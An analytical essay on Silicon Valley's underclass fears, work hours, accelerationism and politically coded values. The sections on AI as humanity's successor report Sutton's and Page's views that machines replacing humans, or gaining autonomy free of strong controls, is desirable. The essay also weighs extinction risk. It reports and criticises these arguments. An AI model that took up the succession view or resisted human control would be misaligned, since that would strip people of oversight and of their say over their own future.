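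Jasmine Sun, a journalist who lives among the people she writes about, says in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (2026) that the essay took two and a half months and more than fifty interviews with researchers, economists and policy specialists. She writes that most people she knows in the AI industry "think the median person is screwed", a view she heard from engineers, investors, libertarians and leftists. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old founder who left Stanford, told her that his peers see this year as a "last chance to be a part of the innovation". But Sun reports that most economists and AI experts do not expect a permanent underclass.

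She writes that engineers at Anthropic muse about a future without work while putting in 80-hour weeks. People in the industry sounded far more worried in private than on the record. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told her that people take jobs they find distasteful because they "feel like there are not that many opportunities to make money in the future".

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026, Sun described longer, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading AI labs. She asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, had no idea. They told her it was a scary time and that they didn't expect many jobs to be left for that teenager.

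The researchers included friends and acquaintances of Sun's, and she did not claim that they were a sample. Their answers aren't strong evidence that the jobs will disappear, since knowing how to train a model doesn't make anyone an expert on labour markets. The answers are better evidence of what the researchers believe, because the researchers gain nothing by privately admitting that they have no advice to give.

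For *Child's Play* (2026) in *Harper's*, Sam Kriss visited San Francisco's young entrepreneurs, including Roy Lee, whose company Cluely has used the slogan "Cheat on everything". According to Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Ideas Mocked Over Penchant for Favoring Young Entrepreneurs with 'Agency'*, Kriss went there to mock, and found investors looking for "agency", roughly the readiness to act without waiting for permission. An extract from Harper's Magazine claims more broadly that the industry used to think it rewarded intelligence and expertise, but that the new generation is above all "desperate to avoid" the permanent underclass. This generalises from a few flamboyant people, who make livelier subjects than more ordinary founders.

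### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the fear is misplaced. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he argues that in most possible futures AI either kills everyone or creates more than enough for all, so money would be useless or unnecessary. Getting rich now would matter only in the "tiny shoreline of possibilities that end in oligarch capture" between those outcomes, where a few owners take everything.

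Even there, Alexander argues, most people would be fine. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, and if he owned galaxies, that would be enough to give everyone else at least a moon. Alexander says the idea is spread by "neurotic well-off people in Silicon Valley" who fear being merely comfortable, rather than by poor people. He tells them to do something worth remembering instead.

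The essay is funny and makes a serious point about priorities, but Alexander asserts without evidence that the shoreline, the range of futures in which a few owners prosper, is tiny. Whether a very rich society shares its wealth depends on who has power in it, and Amodei himself has said that democracy relies on ordinary people having economic leverage. If AI removed that leverage, the range could be wide. The essay also relies on a billionaire's pledge, which is a poor way to reassure people who are afraid of depending on billionaires.

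Alexander also skips the years before machines can do everything. Sun argues that even limited automation will break the career ladder for millions of people, and she quotes the economist Carl Benedikt Frey's warning that "the short run can be a lifetime". The prospect of eventually owning a moon wouldn't help a 45-year-old accountant who loses a job in 2028. Alexander's advice is much stronger for the people he is addressing, who can already afford to do something else.

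### Fearing the sorting and approving of it

The people Sun describes dread falling into a permanent underclass, but that fear alone does not make them social Darwinists. Social Darwinists believe that people succeed on merit, that this success brings progress, and that those who fail should not be helped, and Sun's subjects mostly do not hold these views.

The argument undermines the idea that winners deserve their place. In step three, a person's position depends on what they happen to own when the machines arrive, so an idle heir ends up above a brilliant engineer who started a year too late. If *Harper's* is right that young founders no longer expect talent to count for much, they have moved away from a belief in merit. Praising "agency" restores some of that belief, since it suggests that bold people earn their escape.

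Many of these workers believe that AI will make the world better by providing cheap goods and cures for diseases. They expect those benefits to come from the technology itself, and the cures would work just as well if everybody owned an equal share of the companies. A person can therefore look forward to them without thinking that dividing people into owners and an underclass does any good.

Few of them want the losers to go without help, either. Sun told Qureshi that many AI researchers she knows in San Francisco are excited about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. In April 2026, OpenAI published proposals that included a 32-hour working week, higher taxes on capital gains and a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies. Some of this support for welfare is self-interested and comes from fear of revolution. Palantir's Alex Karp warned that "none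 of us are going to make any money when the country blows up".

Such statements commit the companies to little, however. When Sun asked OpenAI which specific bills it supported, a spokesperson declined to give examples, and Clark would not commit Anthropic's new policy institute to lobbying for redistribution. Sun reads the talk of an underclass as a sign of how much damage the companies will tolerate to build more powerful AI. Her criticism is fair even if the companies don't approve of the damage, because people can regret an outcome and still work towards it if they think others would cause it anyway. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, have argued that the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it.

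A few people do seem to approve of a different contest, the one between humans and machines. At one conference, a participant told Sun that he worried less about what would happen to humans than about a future in which "the monkeys are still running the show". By monkeys he meant humans, and he thought superintelligent machines would deserve the future more. His view comes close to saying that the more capable competitor ought to win. Sun told Qureshi that she had heard such views from influential people but did not think they were common inside the AI labs.

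### A weak job market and a rush of money

Competition may be enough to explain the long hours, without any ideology. Venture investor Inaki Berenguer says that whoever builds first in AI will capture the market and that the window is two to three years, "so you better run faster than everyone else", according to Slashdot's *Some Startups Are Demanding 12-Hour Days, Six Days a Week from Workers*. Because of how venture funds make money, their partners have good reason to want speed and lose little when an exhausted team fails. Other investors warn that the pace will burn people out and make their companies fail, Fortune notes.

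Workers have reasons to agree to these hours. Advertisements for entry-level tech jobs have fallen by a third since 2022, according to figures from the job site Indeed cited by The Guardian. The founder who works seven days a week told the newspaper that "no one hires junior developers any more", and that people now have to build something impressive before they can get a job.

This explains long hours among junior staff better than among top researchers. The researchers who work 80 to 100 hours a week could find another job in days, since Zuckerberg and his rivals have been competing to hire them, and some are already millionaires. They tend to give other reasons for their hours. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, called AI "the most interesting scientific question in the world right now" and said his field was trying to fit twenty years of progress into two, as quoted in PYMNTS's *100-Hour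 Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*.

The timing also suggests that layoffs alone don't explain the increase in Saturday work. If fear of unemployment were the only cause, the increase should have appeared in 2023, just after the big cuts. Ramp found no increase until 2025, when investment in AI companies reached a record. Trump also returned to office that year, so the timing fits a political explanation too. But the increase was concentrated in San Francisco, which makes AI money a more likely cause than national politics, although a local change in culture could produce the same pattern.

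Job advertisements support the same conclusion. In the count by Fast AI Startup Jobs, demanding language was most common at companies that had recently raised a Series B, usually the third large funding round, when a company has customers and must grow fast. It appeared in 7.3% of their postings, compared with 2.5% at the earlier seed stage. Defence companies, whose founders often talk about patriotism and beating China, used it in only 1.2% of theirs. If martial values drove the long hours, defence companies should rank near the top for such language, unless they write more cautious advertisements.

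Competition doesn't require long hours. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer worth about $60 billion, competes with the American companies, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, says it has neither overtime nor performance targets. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't do overtime* (Royle, 2026) contrasts this with Silicon Valley's rush to copy 996. Liang's reason is that "if you push too hard, you can't do research" (ChinaTechNews.com, *DeepSeek's founder says his workers have no KPIs and no overtime*, 2026). Staff receive instructions for only half the working day. This is Liang's own description, but he gave it to his employees, who would know if it was false.

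Earlier booms had long hours too. "Basically everyone works a lot more than 40 hours a week," a tech worker named Orris told Fortune (2016), when most of the Valley's leaders were comfortable Democrats. The Guardian's reporter remembers programmers of that period drinking meal replacements so they could stay at their desks. Workers who spoke to KQED's *Hustle Culture is Back in Silicon Valley* described a return to pre-pandemic habits. Tech workers' worries have changed more than their working habits. In 2016 Orris complained that he needed four roommates to afford a nice house. Ten years later Kyle Finken, an engineer at an AI start-up, said many people were asking themselves, "am I going to have a job in three years?"

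## Accelerationism and its arguments against restraint

Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological development and that attempts to slow it do harm. Its supporters defend it with two different arguments. The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement, start from physics and evolution and conclude that restraint goes against the direction of the universe. Marc Andreessen counts the lives that technology saves and the wealth it creates, and concludes that delay kills people. A person can accept either argument and reject the other, though critics often treat them as one doctrine.

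### The argument from physics

E/acc began on Twitter. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its launch to May 2022, when a user called Beff Jezos announced it. *Forbes* later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. In a conversation with Andreessen, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalled that the founders met in Twitter's live audio rooms, talked about the meaning of life and bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety". EAs, or effective altruists, try to work out how to do the most good, and many fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who interviewed Verdon, describes the movement as a "cultural counterforce" to such fears and to people who want less economic growth.

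The founders set out their reasoning in 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It runs roughly like this:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy and turns more of it into waste heat.
2. Life, evolution and intelligence continue this process, because organisms that reproduce and think get hold of more energy.
3. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources. Markets send the resources to the useful ones, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
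4. Nobody at the top knows enough to steer such a system, and regulation reduces the variety it needs in order to adapt.
5. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and help the process along, towards larger and smarter civilisations.

The physics in step one is real, but it proves less than the founders need. They rely on work by the physicist Jeremy England, who built on a theorem that compares a change with its own reversal. If a small system gives off heat Q to surroundings at temperature T, then

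P(change) / P(reversal) = e^(Q/kT)

where k is a constant of nature. A change that gives off 10kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reversal, which is why eggs don't unscramble. But the formula doesn't compare one change with a different change. It can't tell anyone which of two futures is likelier, let alone that the universe "exponentially favors" the one that uses more energy. England proposed that some kinds of matter drift towards states that absorb energy well. That is a hypothesis about particular physical systems, and a forecast about civilisations needs much more.

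Turning energy into waste heat isn't obviously worth doing, either. A black car park turns nearly all the sunlight that falls on it into waste heat, about as thoroughly as a forest does. The founders avoid this problem by changing their terms. Early in the notes, they say the universe favours matter that converts energy into "entropy" (roughly, disorder). By the end, they say great civilisations convert it into "utility", without explaining the switch.

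They support step four with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their version, the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Take two equal groups of firms, one growing by 10% a year and the other shrinking by 10%. Average growth is zero in the first year and 1% in the second, because the growing firms now make up more of the total. If the rates were 30%, average growth in the second year would be 9%. So variety speeds up selection, but "fitness" here only means growth. If the fastest-growing firms dump their waste in the river, more variety makes dumping spread faster.

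Trial and error also works only if someone survives the mistakes and can learn from them, and people who fear advanced AI are worried about mistakes that would kill everyone.

The claim about knowledge in step four is the best part of the notes. Regulators do work with incomplete information and crude models, and economists have long made this case against central planning. But the argument counts against detailed plans more than against simple rules, since a speed limit works without anyone knowing where each driver is going. It also weakens e/acc's own forecast, because if the economy is too chaotic for anyone to steer, it is hard to see how the founders know where it is heading.

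Even if the first four steps held, the universe might favour something bad. One reader made this point in a comment under the notes, with a story about a doctor who won't treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. Restraint also can't do much harm if physics guarantees progress. The founders could reply that physics creates only a tendency towards progress, which people can help or hinder, but then they need some other reason for helping it.

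This faith in natural sorting is much closer to Herbert Spencer's views than anything Jonathan Weber quoted from tech executives. But the founders are talking about firms, technologies and forms of life. They don't discuss relief for the poor or say that the rich deserve their money.

### The argument from lives saved

In June 2023 Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He argued that intelligence improves almost everything people care about and that AI will give them more of it, so developing AI is "a moral obligation". In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, Andreessen (2023) wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths AI would have prevented, had no one blocked its development, are "a form of murder".

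If AI would lead to drugs that save 500,000 people a year, a one-year delay would result in 500,000 more deaths. This argument applies whether the drugs come from a start-up or a state laboratory, and whether or not evolution favours the companies that make them, so a socialist could use it too. The American government directed the mass production of penicillin during the Second World War, and a delay then would also have led to more deaths.

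The manifesto does use evolutionary language. Andreessen writes, "We believe in competition, because we believe in evolution", and says that markets make natural selection work for us among ideas. The argument about lives would be just as strong without those lines. In the June essay, he says that AI, unlike animals and people, does not take part in "the battle for the survival of the fittest".

Andreessen and e/acc's founders would also change their minds in response to different evidence. If somebody proved that a one-year pause would save more people than it killed, Andreessen would have to support it by his own argument. E/acc's founders could still oppose it, because their aim is more intelligence in the universe, and they value human survival only as far as it serves that aim.

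Andreessen's arithmetic leaves out the people AI might kill. Fortune (2023) asked who was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and also asked about the lives AI could end. Andreessen can more easily answer the first question, since a limit on general-purpose models would also slow the medical research that uses them. The second is much harder for him. About eight billion people are alive today, so if the one-year delay in the example lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by one in 16,000, it would on average save as many lives as were lost to the delay. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey in which 38% of computer scientists put the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction at 10% or more.

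Andreessen's argument therefore depends on the risk being almost zero, and he says it is. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". AI isn't alive and has no goals, he writes, and it won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". But a machine doesn't have to be alive to pursue a goal. The chess program AlphaZero isn't alive, but it defeats people who are trying to stop it from winning. Richard Sutton, a prominent AI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how impressed he was that it sacrifices pieces for a long-term advantage in position.

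His better reply is that delay might not reduce the risk at all. He thinks nobody can contain AI, because it is only "math and code", and that the greatest danger is China getting ahead. If American restraint just lets a more careless developer take the lead, lives are lost to delay without any reduction in risk. Whether that would happen depends on what China would do and whether the two countries could agree on limits, and the essay treats both as settled.

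Optimism about technology doesn't require rejecting restraint. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, Marcus writes that he has founded two AI companies and considers himself a techno-optimist too, which to him means finding the risks and working on them.

The claims about wealth have gaps as well. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of its value, while the other 98% goes to the rest of society. This average for past inventions doesn't show how the 98% is divided among people, or count harm to those who never bought the product. Andreessen also says that comparative advantage, the principle that even the best producer gains by buying some things from others, guarantees high employment. The principle gives some reason to think people will always have something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee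 any minimum earnings, which is the concern behind fears of a permanent underclass.

The manifesto's position on helping people who lose out is more mixed than its reputation suggests. Andreessen sees "no conflict between capitalist profits and a social welfare system that protects the vulnerable", a position a social Darwinist would reject. But he opposes a universal basic income because it "would turn people into zoo animals to be farmed by the state". This echoes Spencer's complaint about poor relief, although Andreessen is objecting more narrowly to a payment that goes to everybody, including people who could work.

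### What they took from Nick Land

A footnote in the e/acc notes credits Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Land, a British philosopher, taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, quote a 1993 passage in which he called the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself from the resources of "its enemy", humanity. In Land's account, this process tears up cultures and traditions and ends with machines replacing carbon-based life, and he didn't promise that people would benefit from it.

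E/acc's founders keep the picture of capitalism as a mind that nobody controls, but they are far more cheerful about it. They expect the process to carry "the light of consciousness" to the stars, and they ground the picture in physics, which the 1993 passage doesn't do. Like Land, they don't insist that humans should survive in their present form. In the notes, they declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and some of them call themselves post-humanists.

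Their one reassurance is that machines without consciousness would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, so there is no need to worry about an intelligent future in which nobody feels anything. They give no evidence for this beyond suggesting that consciousness appears once intelligence is large enough. If they are wrong, the process could fill the galaxy with unfeeling machines, which would be a failure by e/acc's own standard.

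Andreessen borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land but reverses Land's meaning, insisting that the machine is "pro-human" and that "All the machines work for us." The manifesto's list of "patron saints" includes Land and two of e/acc's founders, but it also includes the socialist Bertrand Russell, so being listed is weak evidence of agreement. Land later became a leading writer of the neoreactionary right, which rejects democracy, whereas Andreessen writes in the manifesto that liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace".

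### AI as humanity's successor

Some people in AI think that machines replacing humans could be good. The most famous example is a remark attributed to Google co-founder Larry Page. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's testimony that Page called him a "specieist" in 2015 for favouring humans over future digital life. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that insult.

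Musk's account of his argument with Page makes him look like humanity's defender, and he was suing OpenAI when he gave it in testimony. The story predates the trial, however. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls it "oft-told", and the physicist Max Tegmark described the argument in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. According to a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Page believed that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining digital minds would be wrong. These are all other people's accounts of a private conversation more than ten years ago, so they are poor evidence of what Page thinks now.

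Sutton, who received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 2025, has made the case in public. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* describes him as a distinguished advocate of the view. He told Patel in September 2025 that succession is inevitable for four reasons: no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

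Sutton's point about world government is weaker than he thinks, because countries can restrict one technology without agreeing on everything else, as they did when they phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. The claim that intelligence brings power is plausible when the gap is as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees, but the most powerful people are seldom the most intelligent. Sutton's conclusion is also broader than the word "succession" suggests, because he allows that the successors may be humans enhanced with AI.

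An inevitable outcome can still be terrible, so Sutton needs a separate argument for welcoming this one. He asks people to take "the point of view of the universe". Plants, animals and humans copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and improve themselves and design others. Sutton ranks this change with the formation of stars, planets and life as one of the universe's great stages. He argues that people can choose to see these minds as their offspring and be proud of them.

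Patel objected that kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human and nobody would calmly hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that humanity's record is pretty bad and that people shouldn't feel entitled to a future that suits them. But he also said that change should be voluntary. Most people would presumably refuse to hand over the world, and Sutton would then have to give up either the succession or the requirement that people agree to it.

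Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Richard Sutton argued in 2023 that it may be desirable, even necessary, to give advanced AI autonomy one day. Sutton opposes strong controls on AI in the meantime. In *The future of AI*, the summary of a later talk, he rejects "centralized control based on fear/safety" and recommends decentralised cooperation. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he gave a similar talk in Canada, where he said philosophy was just a hobby.

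Like Sutton, Andreessen opposes central control. But Andreessen thinks AI is safe because people will own and control it, while Sutton expects the most intelligent machines to end up with the power. At most one of them can be right, so they can't both be cited as experts who show that restraint is unnecessary.

Nobody seems to have measured how many people hold the succession view. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked some of its 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A researcher who dreads that outcome could give the same number as one who looks forward to it. In a smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That makes widespread indifference to human extinction unlikely, but a person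 can welcome a good successor and still fear a bad one. Daniel Faggella, for instance, runs a series of interviews about what would make a "worthy successor" to humanity. Sutton was his guest for *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*.

The only other evidence of how many people hold this view is impressionistic. Price called it "a niche position in the AI world" with some influential believers, which matches what Jasmine Sun heard in San Francisco. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says such ideas have "gradually gained momentum" in recent years but gives no figure.

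### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with an essay called *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually does great harm. But he thought AI was different from earlier inventions, because it could become a new kind of mind that overtakes humans. He proposed "d/acc", or defensive accelerationism: speeding up the technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. His examples included vaccines, cleaner indoor air, more secure software and tools that help people check what they read.

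Andreessen also likes defensive technology. In the June essay he recommends using AI for cyberdefence and biological defence, and cryptographic signatures to expose fake videos. He and Buterin disagree about whether defensive technology will arrive in time without special effort. Buterin wanted people to choose defence deliberately, while Andreessen wants to build everything as fast as possible. Companies tend to build too little defensive technology when they can't charge for most of its benefit. Clean air in a school, for example, protects everyone who enters, including people who paid nothing.

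D/acc's main difficulty is that many tools can be used for both defence and attack. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the owner who repairs them and the thief who exploits them, and the advantage may go to whoever runs it first. Buterin has since accepted that defence may not be enough and that restraint can save lives. In a follow-up in January 2025, he discussed making AI's users legally liable for harm and, if that failed, having the means to cut the world's available computing power by at least 90% for a year or two in an emergency.

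### Trust in markets

O'Neill and colleagues object more to e/acc's "blind faith in markets" than to its faith in technology. They write that accelerationists want an eighteenth-century economic system to manage twenty-first-century technology. In their view, companies racing for profit will neglect safety, and AI trained in an economy devoted to endless growth may learn to pursue growth in ways that harm humanity. They would rather treat AI as a commons, cap the use of resources and favour AI that works as a tool over AI that acts on its own.

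Some critics of accelerationism are post-growth economists, who think rich countries should stop pursuing growth for its own sake. Readers who share Andreessen's belief that "everything good is downstream of growth" will reject that premise, but the critics' best argument doesn't depend on it. If an AI company takes a gamble that could kill a billion strangers, its investors would receive the profits and strangers would bear most of the loss. Ordinary economic theory predicts that such a company will take too much risk. Andreessen's praise of markets as discovery machines doesn't answer this argument, because market prices leave out risks that companies impose on strangers without paying for them.

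O'Neill and colleagues also mix up the two arguments for acceleration. They attribute four claims to e/acc: that everything good comes from growth, that free markets organise a technological economy best, that human wants are infinite, and that people should drive intelligence and energy to infinity. All four come almost word for word from Andreessen's manifesto. Their criticism therefore applies directly to him but only in part to e/acc's founders, since someone who wants intelligence to spread through the universe may not mind if markets give too little weight to human deaths.

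### Tech leaders and the Culture novels

Boucher and McAvan, literary scholars at Deakin University in Australia, are interested in what tech leaders read. Musk, Zuckerberg, Amazon's Jeff Bezos and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis have all praised the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, a Scottish socialist who hated the super-rich. The Culture is a society without money or compulsory work, run by benevolent superintelligent machines called Minds. Its secret service, Special Circumstances, deceives and sabotages less enlightened societies for the greater good.

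Boucher and McAvan argue that tech leaders miss the irony in Banks's Culture novels. Banks invites readers to doubt the Culture, but a billionaire who takes it as a blueprint can excuse unemployment and authoritarian politics today as necessary for paradise later. This is a clever reading of the novels, but applying it to the billionaires is speculative, because the evidence about them consists largely of brief compliments, a book-club choice and the names of some rockets. Boucher and McAvan quote nobody who uses Special Circumstances to justify a decision. Andreessen, by their account, prefers Tolkien. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom they include, drew nearly the opposite lesson to the one they fear, that the Culture's values win because they favour democracy and the rule of law.

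They also criticise the moral arithmetic behind some of these visions. If the future could contain 10⁵⁸ digital lives, the ten billion people alive in the middle of this century are one part in 10⁴⁸ of the total, which seems to make them expendable. But if the future is that large, losing it would be the worst thing that could happen, and waiting a few years would sacrifice almost nothing by comparison. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose figures they use, therefore concluded in 2003 that people who reason this way should care far more about safety than about speed.

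Iain M. Banks described the humans in his Culture novels as something between "passengers, pets and parasites". The Minds, the AIs that run the Culture, don't belong to anybody. So several of the people now building AI have praised a future in which humans live very comfortably but are no longer in charge. Hassabis called it "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning one after AI matches human intelligence. This future differs from both Andreessen's promise that all the machines will work for us and Land's prediction that they will replace us.

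### Where the accelerationists stand in 2026

E/acc has no membership list, so nobody can say whether it has grown or shrunk. O'Neill and colleagues state that accelerationism is now influencing AI development, but they don't measure how much. The movement's best-known figures haven't retreated. On 1 January 2026, Andreessen's firm republished a podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto.

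Trump's executive orders on AI have moved policy partly in the accelerationists' direction. This doesn't show that their philosophy persuaded anyone, since a firm with large AI investments would want lighter rules anyway. Verdon and Sutton also have interests in AI. Verdon founded Extropic, which designs AI chips, and Sutton has worked for Keen Technologies, a start-up trying to build human-level AI. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but they are a reason to check the arguments rather than take them on trust.

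Fred Turner, the historian who traced the Valley's links to the counterculture, has noted that accelerationists often claim to be beyond left and right. In the manifesto, for example, Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and says that some of its supporters are left-wing and some right-wing. People who want faster technology can indeed hold different politics. Boucher and McAvan discuss left-wing accelerationists, including Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who hoped to use automation for socialist ends.

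But Andreessen and e/acc also hold the political position that markets should direct the technology and the state should keep out of the way. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a sympathetic blogger welcomes the movement's "radically libertarian slant". The manifesto's list of enemies includes socialism, central planning and "social responsibility". It also includes "blind deference to tradition", which few conservatives would call an enemy, and Andreessen praises technology as the work of "a virtual United Nations of talent from all over the world".

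## Which values are right-coded and which are right-wing

A value is right-coded when observers associate it with the political right, whether or not it is a right-wing position. In arguments about Silicon Valley, people have treated hiring on merit, building weapons, having many children and practising martial arts as signs of a move to the right. Such signs are easy to confuse with three other things:

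- A right-wing policy view is an opinion about what the government should do, such as cutting taxes on capital or deporting more immigrants.
- Support for the Republican Party consists of votes, donations, endorsements or service in a Republican government.
- Social conservatism is the wish to protect traditional family roles, religion and sexual morality.

A founder who hunts and complains about "woke" employees but votes for Democrats and wants higher taxes is right-coded without having any of the other three traits. An investor who sponsors diversity dinners but lobbies to abolish the capital gains tax holds a right-wing policy view that few people will notice.

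Even the tech right (the founders, investors and writers who openly support the American right) doesn't have all of these traits. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech shifts right, somewhat, but minus the Old Guard’s views on trade* describes its members as business-minded and materialist rather than religious. Most still favour immigration, which led to a row between Musk and the Trump ally Steve Bannon. Members disagree with each other about tariffs. Trae Stephens of Anduril considers them a good start, while Brian Chau, who used to run a lobby group for lighter AI rules, suggested that Trump's were capricious.

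Political coding also changes over time, so a company can become right-coded without changing anything it does. For example, the civil rights movement called for employers to ignore race before American conservatives took up the demand.

### Coinbase's ban on workplace politics

In September 2020, Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, told employees to stop discussing political causes or candidates at work unless these affected the company's mission. Some employees had earlier walked out over the company's stance on Black Lives Matter, the movement against police violence. Armstrong offered severance pay to anyone who disagreed with the new rule. Roberts (2020), in *Coinbase sees 5% of employees depart in wake of politics controversy*, reported that about 60 people left with four to six months' pay. Armstrong said that employees from under-represented groups had not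 left in disproportionate numbers.

In his post on the Coinbase blog, Armstrong argued that activism distracts and divides a workforce, and pointed to the internal strife at Google and Facebook. He added that people from different backgrounds may agree that something is a problem but disagree about the solution. He didn't attack diversity efforts, and said Coinbase would continue to use diverse slates, which include under-represented candidates among those considered, for senior jobs and to work on reducing unconscious bias in interviews.

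Critics replied that a company can't opt out of politics, as in Hackett's (2020) *There is no such thing as ‘apolitical culture’*. Armstrong's rule partly supports them, because it allowed Coinbase to take positions on cryptocurrency bills. The company could engage in politics that helped its business, but employees could not use working time for causes they cared about.

Armstrong's rule, as worded, would equally have stopped an employee from campaigning for Trump in the office. But few employees of San Francisco companies were likely to do that in 2020, so in practice the rule mostly restricted left-wing employees. That explains why people saw it as right-wing, even though Armstrong took no position on policing, race or taxes.

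### "Merit, excellence, and intelligence"

In June 2024, Alexandr Wang told the employees of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, that the company would hire for "MEI: merit, excellence, and intelligence", an obvious answer to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). In Scale AI's *Meritocracy at Scale*, he wrote that the company would hire only the best person for each job and treat nobody as a member of a demographic group. He added that choosing people for their race or sex would be "racist and sexist, not to mention illegal".

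Musk and other chief executives praised Scale AI's policy of hiring for MEI, according to Fox Business' *Scale AI CEO explains why his company will hire for MEI*. UnHerd listed the policy with other "apparent shifts to the Right" in tech, such as David Sacks's fundraising. McGlauflin (2024), in *Elon Musk and other DEI critics are latching on to 'MEI'*, reported that experts thought the phrase "MEI" missed the point.

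Wang himself denied that merit and diversity conflict. He wrote that no group has a monopoly on excellence, and that a fair process that casts "a wide net" will therefore produce a varied workforce. His critics can agree and still doubt that a company's ordinary hiring process is fair. Suppose a firm interviews only people its engineers recommend, and most of the engineers attended the same two universities. Even if the firm always chose the best interviewee, it could miss better candidates it never met.

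A diverse slate is one way to widen a search for candidates. It affects who gets an interview, but the firm can still hire the strongest candidate. A quota for job offers may force the firm to reject that candidate. Wang's principle therefore rules out quotas but not slates, though he didn't say whether Scale would use slates.

Wang's policy is right-coded mainly because of who cheered it and because it mocked the initials "DEI". His text borrows Martin Luther King's phrase about judging people by "the content of their character", and American law has banned racial discrimination in hiring since 1964. The policy is also a rule for one employer's hiring, not an opinion about what the government should do. Wang would be expressing such an opinion if he asked the state to forbid other firms from running diversity programmes.

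### Meta and "masculine energy"

Meta made several changes within about ten days in January 2025. It replaced its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, with Joel Kaplan, a prominent Republican. Dana White, a friend of Trump's who runs the martial arts company UFC, joined its board. Axios' *Meta kills DEI programs* (2025) reports both appointments, along with a $1 million donation to Trump's inauguration. Meta then ended third-party fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on insulting immigrants and transgender people. On 10 January it told employees that it was closing its diversity programmes.

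In a memo printed by Axios (2025), Meta said it would stop using diverse candidate slates, stop favouring minority-owned suppliers and disband its diversity team. It explained that "the legal and policy landscape" was changing, that the Supreme Court had signalled a new approach, and that some people now took "DEI" to mean preferential treatment. Meta insisted that it had never made decisions based on race or gender and only wanted to avoid giving that impression.

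Platformer's *Meta just killed its diversity, equity and inclusion program* called the changes an "embrace of MAGA ideology", after Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again". The legal explanation has some merit, since lawsuits against diversity programmes had become a real risk for employers. But it can't explain why Meta changed its rules on insults in the same week, or why the company wanted Dana White on its board. Meta also partly admitted the political motive when its memo cited the "legal and policy landscape", because Trump's election win had changed the policy landscape.

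Meta went further than Armstrong or Wang. It moved its practices on diversity and on speech about immigrants and gender in the direction Republicans wanted. These changes were right-wing in substance, whatever Zuckerberg believed.

Fortune's *Zuckerberg says most companies need more ‘masculine energy’* (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that corporate culture had become "neutered" and that it is good when a culture "celebrates the aggression a bit more". He also said he wanted both masculine and feminine energy, that many companies probably feel too masculine to women who join them, and that women should be able to succeed there.

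Zuckerberg's remark is little more than right-coded, because it doesn't imply any policy on pay, parental leave or anything else. Its most socially conservative part is the assumption that women "naturally" have a different energy from men. *‘Headed for technofascism’* (2025) connects the remark with the 1990s, when an influential Valley publication ran a cover story lamenting the "pussification" of tech, and argues that the industry's right-wing roots are old. If so, such language is poor evidence of a recent change in values.

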